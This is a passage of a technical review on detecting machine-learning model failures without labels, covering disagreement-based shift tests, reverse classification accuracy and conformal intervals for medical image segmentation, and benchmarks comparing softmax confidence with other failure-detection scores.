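where p is the probability that the critic gives to the deployed model's predicted class. They present a proof that minimizing the new loss does maximize the discrepancy, for any number of classes. That seems too strong for three or more classes. In the example, the new loss is lowest when melanoma gets 44%, no matter how the critic divides the other 56%. If all of it goes to "mole", the critic disagrees, as it should. If the other two classes get 28% each, the critic still predicts melanoma, but the loss is exactly the same. The new loss therefore allows the right answer without guaranteeing it.

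When Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shifts and models, the new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. The resulting bounds were more reliable, but they still failed more often than δ allowed when δ was small. In a harder test, the researchers altered some of the target images to widen the gap between the true error and the bound. When they altered half of the images, the new loss found the largest discrepancy every time.

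The old and new losses are equivalent when there are only two classes, so none of this affects a cancer classifier that predicts only benign or malignant.

### Testing for harmful shift

If a hospital only needs to know whether to stop using a model, a yes-or-no test could be enough. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test meant to detect only shifts that may make the model worse. It trains critics to classify the source data correctly while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small target sample. If they disagree much more often than critics do on new source data, the test reports a harmful shift.

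Suppose critics typically disagree with the deployed model on 3 of 20 new source photographs. If they disagree on 4 of 20 target photographs, the training data apparently determine the right answers for those almost as well as for source photographs, even if the two sets look different. If they disagree on 12, many of the deployed model's answers are arbitrary, since other classifiers fit the source data just as well and give different answers. The test does not show which of the 12 predictions are wrong, because the critics were trained to disagree wherever they could.

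Marchant and colleagues ran this test on heart disease data with five levels of severity, using Ginsberg and colleagues' original loss and a loss of their own. The AUC here is the chance that a shifted sample produces a stronger signal than an unshifted one.

| Target patients | Original loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The test therefore needs far fewer cases than the error bound, but it is designed for covariate shift. If a disease becomes rarer or doctors change how they diagnose it, the model can get worse without increasing how much the critics can disagree.

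Detectron also needs the source data whenever it trains new critics, and a hospital that bought its model may not have that data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a monitor that also relies on disagreement but needs no training data once the model is in use. D3M's detection rate varied more between runs, so it needs more careful tuning before deployment.

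## How can a medical image segmentation be checked without a reference?

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for instance as liver or not liver, and so outlines the organ. In 3D scans it labels voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Clinicians use these outlines to plan radiotherapy and measure organs. To check an outline directly, they need a reference, usually an expert's own outline of the same image.

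The most common measure of agreement is the Dice score. If A is the set of pixels in the model's outline and B the set in the expert's, then

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the model marks 80 pixels as liver, the expert marks 100, and 72 pixels are in both sets, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(80 + 100), or 0.80. The score ranges from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Because an outline can be partly right, researchers often use 1 − Dice as the loss in selective prediction instead of counting each case as right or wrong.

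SUDO needs a group of cases because each photograph has only one label. A single segmented scan has thousands of labelled pixels, so researchers can train a model on the pseudo-labels of that scan alone.

### Reverse classification accuracy

Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, turned this idea into a test of individual outlines. Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) has four steps:

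1. Run the deployed model on the new image and treat its outline as correct.
2. Train another model, the reverse segmenter, on that image and outline alone.
3. Run the reverse segmenter on reference images that experts have already outlined.
4. Compute the Dice score for each reference image. The highest one is the estimate for the new outline.

If F is the reverse segmenter and J₁ to J_m are the reference images with expert outlines G₁ to G_m, the formula is

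estimated Dice = max over k of Dice(F(J_k), G_k)

The most successful reverse segmenter in the 2017 study used registration, which deforms the new image to match a reference image and applies the same deformation to the predicted outline. Suppose the deployed model missed a third of the liver. If the two images match perfectly, the transferred outline also misses a third of the reference liver. Its Dice score is 2 × (2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.80, the same as the true score of the original prediction. In practice the match is imperfect, so even a correct outline scores below 1, and RCA tends to underestimate quality.

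RCA uses the maximum score across the reference images because a segmenter built from one patient works only on similar patients. A correct outline should transfer well to at least one of these images, while a poor one should transfer badly to all of them. But one high score by chance can hide a poor outline.

### The 2017 study

Valindria and colleagues used whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers. Experts had outlined 15 organs and bones in each, which gave 525 structures. Three different segmentation models outlined the same structures, and the researchers compared RCA's estimates with the true Dice scores. They also sorted the outlines into bad (below 0.6), medium (0.6 to 0.8) and good. The ranges below cover the three models:

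| Reverse segmenter | Correlation with true Dice | Average error | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 81% to 89% |
| Random forest | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 62% to 78% |
| Small neural network | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 59% to 69% |

Some of these cases were easy for RCA because one model failed to find most of the adrenal glands. That left no outline to transfer, so RCA's estimate of zero was automatically right. Excluding such cases lowered the correlation for that model from 0.97 to 0.89, even with registration.

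Few outlines of large organs had failed, so Valindria and colleagues deliberately weakened one model to produce more failures. Registration then put 92.8% of outlines in the correct category. The small neural network reached 92.4%, although its estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true scores. It often estimated a score of zero, so most of the outlines must have been bad, and labelling every outline "bad" would have been almost as accurate. Registration's correlation of 0.88 is therefore better evidence for the method than its 92.8% accuracy.

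The exception was the bladder, where RCA missed failures. Bladders are very bright in some of these scans, and the reverse segmenter could apparently learn what they look like even from a bad outline.

The study did not test RCA under distribution shift. A new scanner could lower the estimate even for a perfect outline, because the reverse segmenter learns from the new scanner's image and is then applied to reference images from the old one. SUDO partly avoids this problem by comparing two classifiers trained on the same photographs, but RCA relies on the performance of a single segmenter. If the new scanner lowers every estimate by a similar amount, RCA can still rank outlines from that scanner, but a fixed cut-off will reject good ones.

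### Faster estimates without training

*ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) replaces registration, which took about a minute per image in the paper's tests, with in-context segmentation models. These models can segment a new kind of structure after seeing one or a few examples, with no further training. The model uses the new image and its outline as the example for segmenting the reference images.

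They tried two such models. UniverSeg, trained on 53 medical datasets, took 0.37 seconds per image. SAM 2, a general model for images and video, took 0.70 seconds. It treats the new image and a reference image as two frames of a video and follows the outlined object from one to the other.

Cosarinsky and colleagues also choose the reference images separately for each case. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, and the method retrieves the reference images whose features are most similar to the new image's. On liver scans and chest X-rays, this gave better estimates than random reference images. In the main comparison across ten datasets, eight retrieved images were enough for the in-context models to do about as well as registration, and sometimes better. For cell nuclei in breast tissue, SAM 2's estimates had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true Dice scores.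 Registration failed completely on the nuclei, which is unsurprising since the nuclei in two tissue samples have no matching positions.

In a separate test, they compared RCA with two of the uncertainty methods described earlier, test-time augmentation and Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the size of each method's correlation with the true Dice score:

| Structure | RCA, SAM 2 | RCA, UniverSeg | Test-time augmentation | Monte Carlo dropout |
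|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, CT | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Lungs, X-ray | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Heart, X-ray | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

RCA also predicted the average distance between the two outlines well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.97. In the 2017 study, the correlation for this measure was only 0.02 when the reverse segmenter was a random forest.

The comparison probably makes RCA look better than it is. Cosarinsky and colleagues summarized each image's uncertainty by averaging the entropy of its pixels, which is a weak method, as later results in this section show. They also obtained outlines of varying quality by saving networks partway through training. A partly trained network may fail in ways that a fully trained one would not when applied to images from a new scanner.

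### Prediction intervals for the Dice score

A clinician can't tell from a single estimate of 0.80 whether the true score could be 0.60. ConfIC-RCA therefore uses conformal prediction to add an interval. This method requires calibration images that both a model and an expert have outlined.

For each calibration image, one runs RCA on 32 reference images and takes the 30th and 90th percentiles of the resulting Dice scores, q_low and q_high. If y is the true Dice score, the error score is

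s = max(q_low − y, y − q_high)

The error score is positive when y lies outside the range between the two percentiles. As with classifiers, the threshold t for a 90% hit rate is the error score at position 0.9 × (n + 1). The interval for a new image runs from q_low − t to q_high + t. If the percentiles are 0.70 and 0.82 and t is 0.05, the interval is 0.65 to 0.87.

The next table shows how often the interval contained the true score. PHiSeg is a network that produces many plausible outlines for the same image. Its intervals use Dice scores estimated from its softmax probabilities, so they depend on confidence.

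| Task | SAM 2 | UniverSeg | Registration | PHiSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, CT | 90.5% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Fetal head, ultrasound (HC18) | 87.1% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 93.5% | 93.5% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Cell nuclei | 91.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| Skin lesions (PH2) | 82.1% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
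| Fetal head and pubic joint, ultrasound | 86.1% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 92.6% |
| Heart, MRI | 90.7% | 87.6% | 94.6% | 91.5% |
| White blood cells (CV) | 94.8% | 90.5% | 93.8% | 80.7% |
| White blood cells (JTSC) | 90.9% | 85.1% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Average | 89.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 89.9% |

All four methods averaged close to 90%. RCA with SAM 2 or registration had an advantage over PHiSeg because its intervals were usually narrower.

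### Why a new scanner breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely. With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th-lowest error score. If the new image is exchangeable with them, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

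If new images come from a different scanner, where RCA's estimates are less accurate, the error score might exceed the threshold half the time, so the interval would contain the true score only half the time. The clinic can see that the images look different, but it can't measure how much RCA's errors have grown without expert outlines.

Cosarinsky and colleagues attribute the low hit rates in their table to shifts of this kind between calibration and test images. But the average rates are close to the target, so much of the variation could be due to chance. Each test set contained a tenth of a dataset, and PH2 has only 200 images, so its 179 test outlines must come from about 20 images. Their simulation with exchangeable scores reached 90%, which confirms that the formula works but doesn't show that a shift caused the shortfalls.

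In another experiment, on liver scans, intervals calibrated on 200 outlines contained the true score only 54% of the time. With 1,000 outlines, the figure was 78%. If the data were exchangeable, it should average at least 90% for any calibration set large enough to set the threshold. Neighbouring slices of one patient's scan resemble each other, and a few hundred outlines may come from very few patients. A hospital should therefore judge the size of its calibration set by the number of patients.

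Under covariate shift, weighting the calibration images can help, just as weighting the source photographs gave the correct error rate for one of the two clinics with identical photographs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds again if the correct weights are known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. In *COMPASS*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2025) estimated the weights with a classifier that tells calibration images from test images, and computed intervals for the area of a lesion or tumour. After they changed the mix of diagnoses, only the versions of their method that adjusted the network's deeper features kept the intended hit rate on both datasets. They warn that the weights may be inaccurate when the two sets of images overlap little, as they might with a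 very different scanner.

### From pixel confidence to a score for the whole image

A segmentation network gives a probability for every pixel, and there are many ways to combine these into one confidence score. Averaging the entropy over the whole image makes large organs look less reliable than small ones, because they have longer edges and edge pixels are usually uncertain even in a good outline. If an outline is nearly empty, almost every pixel is labelled background, and the network may be sure of all of them. *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) reports 99.96% confidence for such an outline on a dental X-ray. Across that dataset, confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating good outlines from bad ones (AUC 0.43).

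Measuring disagreement between complete outlines works better. Several networks segment the same image, and the pairwise Dice score is the average Dice score over all pairs of their outlines. With five networks there are ten pairs, and if all ten overlap closely, the score is near 1 and the segmentation is probably good.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared such methods on brain tumours, kidney tumours, hearts, prostates and lungs with Covid-19. Most of the test sets included a shift: scanners from other manufacturers for the hearts, other institutions for the prostates and lungs, and more low-grade tumours for the brain set. They scored the methods by AURC, with 1 − Dice as the loss.

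Pairwise Dice between five networks was the best method overall, and pairwise Dice between Monte Carlo dropout passes was a close second. A single network's average entropy was clearly better than a random ranking only for hearts and prostates. For Covid-19 and kidney tumours, the best method's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than average entropy's, so the Dice score of the accepted outlines was more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all thresholds. Part of the gain came from the ensemble's better outlines, but its uncertainty also ranked failures better on every 3D dataset except kidney tumours.

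Another method measured how far an image's features were from those of the training images. It was the best at recognizing shifted images on most datasets but was not among the best at finding bad outlines.

Ensembles miss errors that their members share. In one kidney scan, all five networks outlined the same wrong region, so their agreement was high. RCA might catch such an error, because it compares the transferred outline with experts' outlines instead of other networks'. Zenk and colleagues describe RCA but do not test it.

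### Newer tests on scans from other sources

Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT-Seg*, trained networks to outline 126 structures and tested them on external CT and MRI scans. Disagreement among five networks detected failures (structures with a Dice score below 0.7) with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, better than a single network's entropy. A clinician who reviewed the 20% of structures with the most disagreement would find 75% to 81% of the failures.

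These AUROC figures exclude structures that the networks missed entirely, because an absent outline has no uncertainty to measure. Each type of network had 75 to 88 such failures. A simple rule can flag a missing liver, since every patient has one, but not a missing tumour. RCA also cannot distinguish a missed tumour from a correctly empty outline, because it gives every empty outline a score of zero.

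Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, looked for a similar signal in one network. Their method replaces the mean and spread of the network's internal features with those from a training scan, then draws the outline again. A large change suggests that the outline depends on the scan's appearance. They do this with four training scans and average the disagreement.

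They tested it on two collections of brain tumour scans, BraTS and UTSW, and counted the worst 20% of outlines in each test as failures. The table gives the AUROC for detecting them:

| Score | BraTS to UTSW | UTSW to BraTS | Within BraTS | Within UTSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy inside the predicted tumour | 0.807 | 0.760 | 0.871 | 0.905 |
| Disagreement of three networks | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.930 | 0.852 |
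| Replaced features | 0.893 | 0.842 | 0.932 | 0.826 |
| Replaced features and entropy | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.923 | 0.920 |

Entropy was the weakest score in both transfers between collections, but within UTSW it did better than the ensemble. Combining entropy with the replaced features gave the best average, although Le and colleagues chose this combination using the same data and say it needs independent validation.

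A model's confidence in each pixel can still help identify wrong pixels when the model fails badly. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), strong artificial noise and blur reduced the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. A clinician would gain little from this, because an outline with a Dice score of 0.186 has to be redrawn anyway.

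### RCA against ensemble disagreement

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, compared RCA with pairwise Dice under real shifts. They trained five networks on prostate MRI from one hospital and tested them on 86 scans from five other sources, where the average Dice score ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. They did the same for the hippocampus, a small brain structure, with 320 cases from two other sources.

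They also tested scores that measure how far a case is from correctly outlined training cases. One uses only the shape of the outline, such as its roundness and largest diameter. Another uses a pretrained network's features from the part of the image inside the outline, and a third uses features of the whole image. The table gives the excess AURC within each source, averaged over sources, where lower is better:

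| Score | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| RCA with registration | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Pairwise Dice of five networks | 0.037 | about 0.015 |
| Shape of the outline | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Features inside the outline | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Features of the whole image | 0.073 | 0.029 |

(The ensemble's hippocampus value is derived from the differences Joham and colleagues report.) RCA had the best average, but the ensemble did better on the hippocampus, and the two methods' confidence intervals for the prostate overlap widely. RCA is therefore at least competitive with ensemble disagreement under these shifts, but not clearly better.

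Joham and colleagues ranked the cases from each source separately because a combined ranking can be misleading. Suppose nearly all outlines are good at one hospital and bad at another. A score that only distinguishes the hospitals would rank the combined cases almost perfectly but be useless to a clinician at either one. Zenk and colleagues used combined rankings, so some of the differences they found may reflect how well each method separates hospitals. When Joham and colleagues combined all sources, the ensemble and RCA performed best. Within sources, RCA performed best, and the ensemble did about as well as the features inside the outline.

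The choice of method may depend on what a hospital can access. Pairwise Dice needs outlines from several networks, which a commercial product may not provide. RCA works with any finished outline but needs reference images with expert outlines, and its registration step can fail unnoticed. The shape score needs only the outline and a few stored statistics, and within sources its results were not distinguishable from RCA's. However, both the shape score and registration may work less well for tumours, whose shapes are less regular than those of prostates and hippocampi.

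## Which scores do best in selective prediction benchmarks under shift?

In 2022, several research communities were developing scores to detect a classifier's errors, but each tested its methods differently. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four of these communities in one benchmark, FD-Shifts, and none beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of shifts. Later benchmarks have found scores that do better, but the gains are usually small or limited to certain models and shifts.

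### FD-Shifts

FD-Shifts uses six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers, and three kinds of shifted test images. Some show classes from training in a new form, such as animals at new camera locations, slides from another hospital or unfamiliar breeds. Others have artificial distortions such as noise or blur. The rest belong to classes the classifier has never seen, so all its predictions on them are wrong.

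Several scores use the softmax output, either from one pass or averaged over 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain. The table gives the AURC for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better.

| Score | Wildlife, new locations | Objects, new varieties | Tissue slides, new hospital | CIFAR-100, new varieties | CIFAR-10, distorted |
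|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.5 | 175 | 143 | 230 | 93.0 |
| The same, averaged over dropout passes | 65.9 | 173 | 151 | 217 | 81.4 |
| Largest raw logit | 87.8 | 188 | 143 | 233 | 94.0 |
| ConfidNet | 144 | 176 | 132 | 232 | 88.8 |
| Deep Gamblers | 88.8 | 185 | 218 | 376 | 88.8 |

One of the two softmax scores is best in every column except the tissue slides, where ConfidNet leads. But ConfidNet's AURC on the wildlife photographs is about twice softmax's. Softmax came out best overall because it was never far behind, while the specialized methods often failed on data unlike what their developers had used.

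Jaeger and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. It did much worse than softmax on the wildlife photographs (170 against 70.6) and the tissue slides (95.1 against 62.5). It did better than softmax in some tests with new classes, where every image from a new class counts as an error, such as when a CIFAR-10 classifier received pictures from another collection (185 against 208).

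The benchmark also showed that rounding makes softmax look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the raw-logit margin exceeds about 17, so margins of 20 and 30 give the same confidence. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions and lowered the failure AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues therefore used 64 bits. Without this precaution, a new score may appear better than softmax only because of the rounding.

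### When raw-logit margins do better

The raw-logit margin avoids the rounding problem because it doesn't use the softmax. Liang and colleagues tested it on EVA, a large ImageNet model with 88.8% accuracy. The test data combined ordinary ImageNet photographs, distorted versions of them and photographs of unknown classes. The table gives the selective risk in percent, averaged over all coverage levels up to the one stated. Energy is a smoothed version of the largest logit, and the nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training examples.

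| Score | Coverage up to 10% | Up to 50% | Up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-logit margin | 0.34 | 1.20 | 5.43 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 5.21 | 3.75 | 6.56 |
| Entropy | 7.04 | 5.10 | 7.61 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1.24 | 2.98 | 7.16 |
| Energy | 14.1 | 11.0 | 11.8 |

The margin's advantage is greatest at low coverage. Softmax has a higher average risk in the first column than in the second, so some of EVA's most confident predictions must have been wrong. Distribution shift was not the main cause, since on ordinary ImageNet photographs alone the average risk up to 10% coverage was 3.20 for softmax and 0.16 for the margin.

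The margin's advantage did not hold for other models and data. On wildlife photographs that included new locations, the margin and softmax had almost the same risk over all levels of coverage (10.0% and 10.1%), but softmax had lower risk up to 10% coverage (1.38% against 1.84%). On product reviews that included new reviewers, softmax had slightly lower risk overall (14.0% against 14.2%).

Softmax might also have done better on EVA with a different temperature, so a fair comparison would first tune the temperature on validation data. For a two-class cancer classifier, the margin's only benefit would be protection against rounding.

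### Separate thresholds for errors and outliers

A deployed classifier may receive both difficult images of known classes and images of unknown classes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that no single score handles both well. They accept a prediction only if its softmax confidence passes one threshold and a separate outlier score passes another. A lesion classifier could use the outlier score to reject a photograph of a shoe, and confidence to reject a borderline mole.

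To evaluate such a pair of scores, they find the combination of thresholds with the lowest selective risk at each level of coverage, then compute a two-score AURC from these risks. They count accepted outliers as errors and measure coverage on known classes only.

The table shows results for two classifiers, again multiplied by 1,000. Similar outliers resemble the known classes. Distant outliers include handwritten digits and textures for CIFAR-100, and textures and wild plants and animals for ImageNet.

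| Score | CIFAR-100, similar outliers | CIFAR-100, distant outliers | ImageNet, similar outliers | ImageNet, distant outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 339.5 | 464.7 | 252.5 | 99.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 220.8 | 347.1 | 261.2 | 102.7 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
| Softmax and nearest neighbour | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |

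Softmax on its own beats both distances in every column except the second. Adding a distance to softmax helps most with distant outliers on ImageNet and very little with similar outliers on CIFAR-100.

These improvements are partly due to how the metric is defined. A pair of scores can never do worse than softmax alone, because one can set the outlier threshold so low that it rejects nothing. Computing the metric also involves choosing the thresholds using the true labels of the test data, which a hospital doesn't have. Even pairing softmax with itself lowers the AURC slightly, from 202.6 to 202.4.

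Li and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, then applied those thresholds to new CIFAR-100 images with handwritten digits as outliers. The F1 score is high when the system accepts correct predictions and rejects everything else.

| Scores | Thresholds from validation data | Best thresholds for the test data |
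|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Outlier score (ReAct) | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still beat the better single score by 1.1 points. But the pair lost 5.9 points because its thresholds did not suit the new outliers, so choosing good thresholds mattered more than adding a second score.

Better training also helped more than most second scores did. Li and colleagues' SURE+ training recipe lowered the AURC of softmax on CIFAR-100 with similar outliers from about 202 to 173. Part of this improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

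### Can feature distances add to confidence?

In October 2026, Shin and Kim investigated why distances often do worse than softmax even though they use much more information. They found that a distance in the full feature space mostly measures how well an image fits one class rather than another, which the classifier already uses to compute its confidence. For instance, measuring distance within the predicted class, instead of to all training images, improved failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

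Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation before measuring a distance:

1. Collect the network's features for all correctly classified training images.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. What remains of each image's features is its residual.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual in its predicted class.
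4. Convert this distance to the share of correctly classified validation images that are at least as unusual. Do the same for softmax confidence, using the share that are no more confident.
5. Combine the two shares, s_r for the residual and s_m for softmax, into one score: w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r.

Shin and Kim chose the weight w using ordinary validation images, with values ranging from 0.70 to 0.95. Suppose w is 0.9 and two photographs both have s_m = 0.60. If s_r is 0.50 for the first and 0.02 for the second, their scores are −0.53 and −0.85. The unusual residual lowers the second photograph's score as much as a drop in s_m from 0.60 to 0.42 would.

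The tests used five ImageNet networks and 77 shifted test sets: 15 distortions, each at five strengths, one set of difficult natural photographs, and one set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the average excess AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the networks. SIRC is an earlier method that combines softmax with a residual.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
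|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| Trust Score | 69.3 | 62.7 | 89.6 |
| Largest raw logit | 84.7 | 89.7 | 123.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 270.5 | 247.1 | 193.8 |
| SIRC with residual | 60.1 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| CANARY | 57.8 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

On all three networks, softmax confidence beat every baseline that did not include it. CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and test set, and its worst result was only slightly below softmax's. It therefore seems a safe addition, but even on EfficientNet-B4, where it helped most, it removed only 11% of the excess AURC. The 19 baselines did not include the raw-logit margin.

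CANARY's gains were larger where softmax was weaker. On ordinary images, softmax had failure AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. Under shift, CANARY added 0.08 percentage points to the first version's AUROC and 0.42 to the second's. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation data to judge roughly how much CANARY will help.

CANARY cannot detect an error if the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class and leaves no unusual residual. SUDO misses the same kind of error.

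Adding a distance to a confidence score can also make it worse at detecting errors. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) combined softmax, entropy and the distance to the centre of the predicted class. It tested one trained network, and only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it provides no evidence about shift. The failure AUROC was 0.923 for softmax, 0.822 for the distance and 0.881 for the combination. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combination.

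The two studies combined their signals differently. Shin and Kim tuned a single weight to get the best ranking, and the weight can approach 1 if the residual adds nothing. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 images, only 76 of which were errors. That method optimizes for accurate error probabilities rather than the best ranking. The regression also used a full-space distance, the kind of measure that Shin and Kim found largely redundant.

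Gogulapati also tested how many predictions each score could accept with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% were wrong. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal combination 80.6%. With 250, entropy still accepted 70.8%, but neither the combination nor the distance alone could provide the guarantee.

The reason is that the guarantee had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once, which made it strict. With so few images, a rule had to accept at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or at least 220 with one error. A score that ranks even one error very high can easily fail this test. The guarantee also applies only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

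### Testing predictions with small changes

Another approach is to alter an image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used six mild changes, such as a small rotation, added noise and blur. On ordinary images, the consistency score was worse on average than softmax confidence for every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its failure AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

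Consistency mostly repeats information that the raw-logit margin already contains. To change a prediction with margin m, an alteration must close the gap between the two largest logits. The smallest way to do this is to lower the top logit by m/2 and raise the other by m/2. This is a change of length

√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

Photograph A from the earlier example has a margin of 2, so its logits must move by at least 1.41 to change the predicted class. For photograph B, with a margin of 1, the minimum is 0.71. Consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh measured this movement on ordinary images and found that its size predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

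When confidence was misleading, however, consistency signals beat the margin. This happened on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and the gain was larger when the model was more overconfident. The gain did not carry over to types of shift that Kalita and Singh had not included when fitting the method, so a hospital would need to know in advance what kind of shift to expect.

### How the metric changes the winner

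A method can improve selective prediction by making fewer errors or by ranking its errors better. Suppose system X has 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.80, while system Y has 85% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.88. Y ranks its errors better, but the formula for AUGRC given earlier favours X:

- X: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.023
- Y: 0.12 × 0.85 × 0.15 + ½ × 0.15² = 0.027

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower AURC.

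A training method can also raise accuracy while making softmax confidence less useful for selective prediction. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 77.8%, but the AURC of softmax worsened from about 202 to 258 when the test data included similar outliers.

Two metrics can rank scores differently even when all the scores are for the same classifier. In Shin and Kim's tests, Trust Score matched or beat softmax in 130 of 385 combinations by excess AURC, but in only 17 by failure AUROC. Trust Score probably removed some very confident errors, which weigh heavily in excess AURC, but ranked the remaining cases less well.

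According to Traub and colleagues, selective risk is relevant to a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted, while generalized risk is better for comparing methods over all thresholds. A hospital that has already decided how many cases its doctors can review can compare the number of errors at that level of coverage, without needing AURC or AUGRC.

### How the mix of cases changes the winner

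One score can do better than another within every group of cases but worse when the groups are combined. Suppose a test contains sharp and blurred photographs, with the same error rate in both groups. Score A ranks every correct prediction above every error within each group, but it gives every sharp photograph a higher value than any blurred one. Score B has a failure AUROC of 0.80 both within each group and when comparing photographs from different groups.

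If half the photographs are blurred, half of the pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction come from the same group, and A orders all of these correctly. The other half combine a sharp photograph with a blurred one, and A orders only half of these correctly. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Other mixes give these results:

| Share of blurred photographs | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
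|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, studied how often such reversals occur. They compared softmax, entropy, the raw-logit margin and energy in pairs on ImageNet photographs distorted at three strengths, which gave 18 comparisons. They identified the winner of each comparison on one set of photographs and checked it on another.

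With the distortions sorted into four families, one score did better in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons. In all 15, that score stayed ahead on the second set for every possible mix of the families. With all 15 types of distortion treated separately, one score did better on every type in 14 comparisons. It stayed ahead for every mix in ten of these, and three were unresolved. In the last, between the margin and energy at the greatest distortion strength, the score that had done better fell behind by at least 0.05 for some mix.

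Reversals were more common among 35 uncertainty scores for a language model's answers on four tasks. In 239 comparisons, one score won on all four tasks, but in 66 of these comparisons the winning score lost on some mix of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank within the task. The definition of a correct answer also mattered. Of 62 reversals they found in the first half of the data, only 13 held in the second half under all three definitions they tried.

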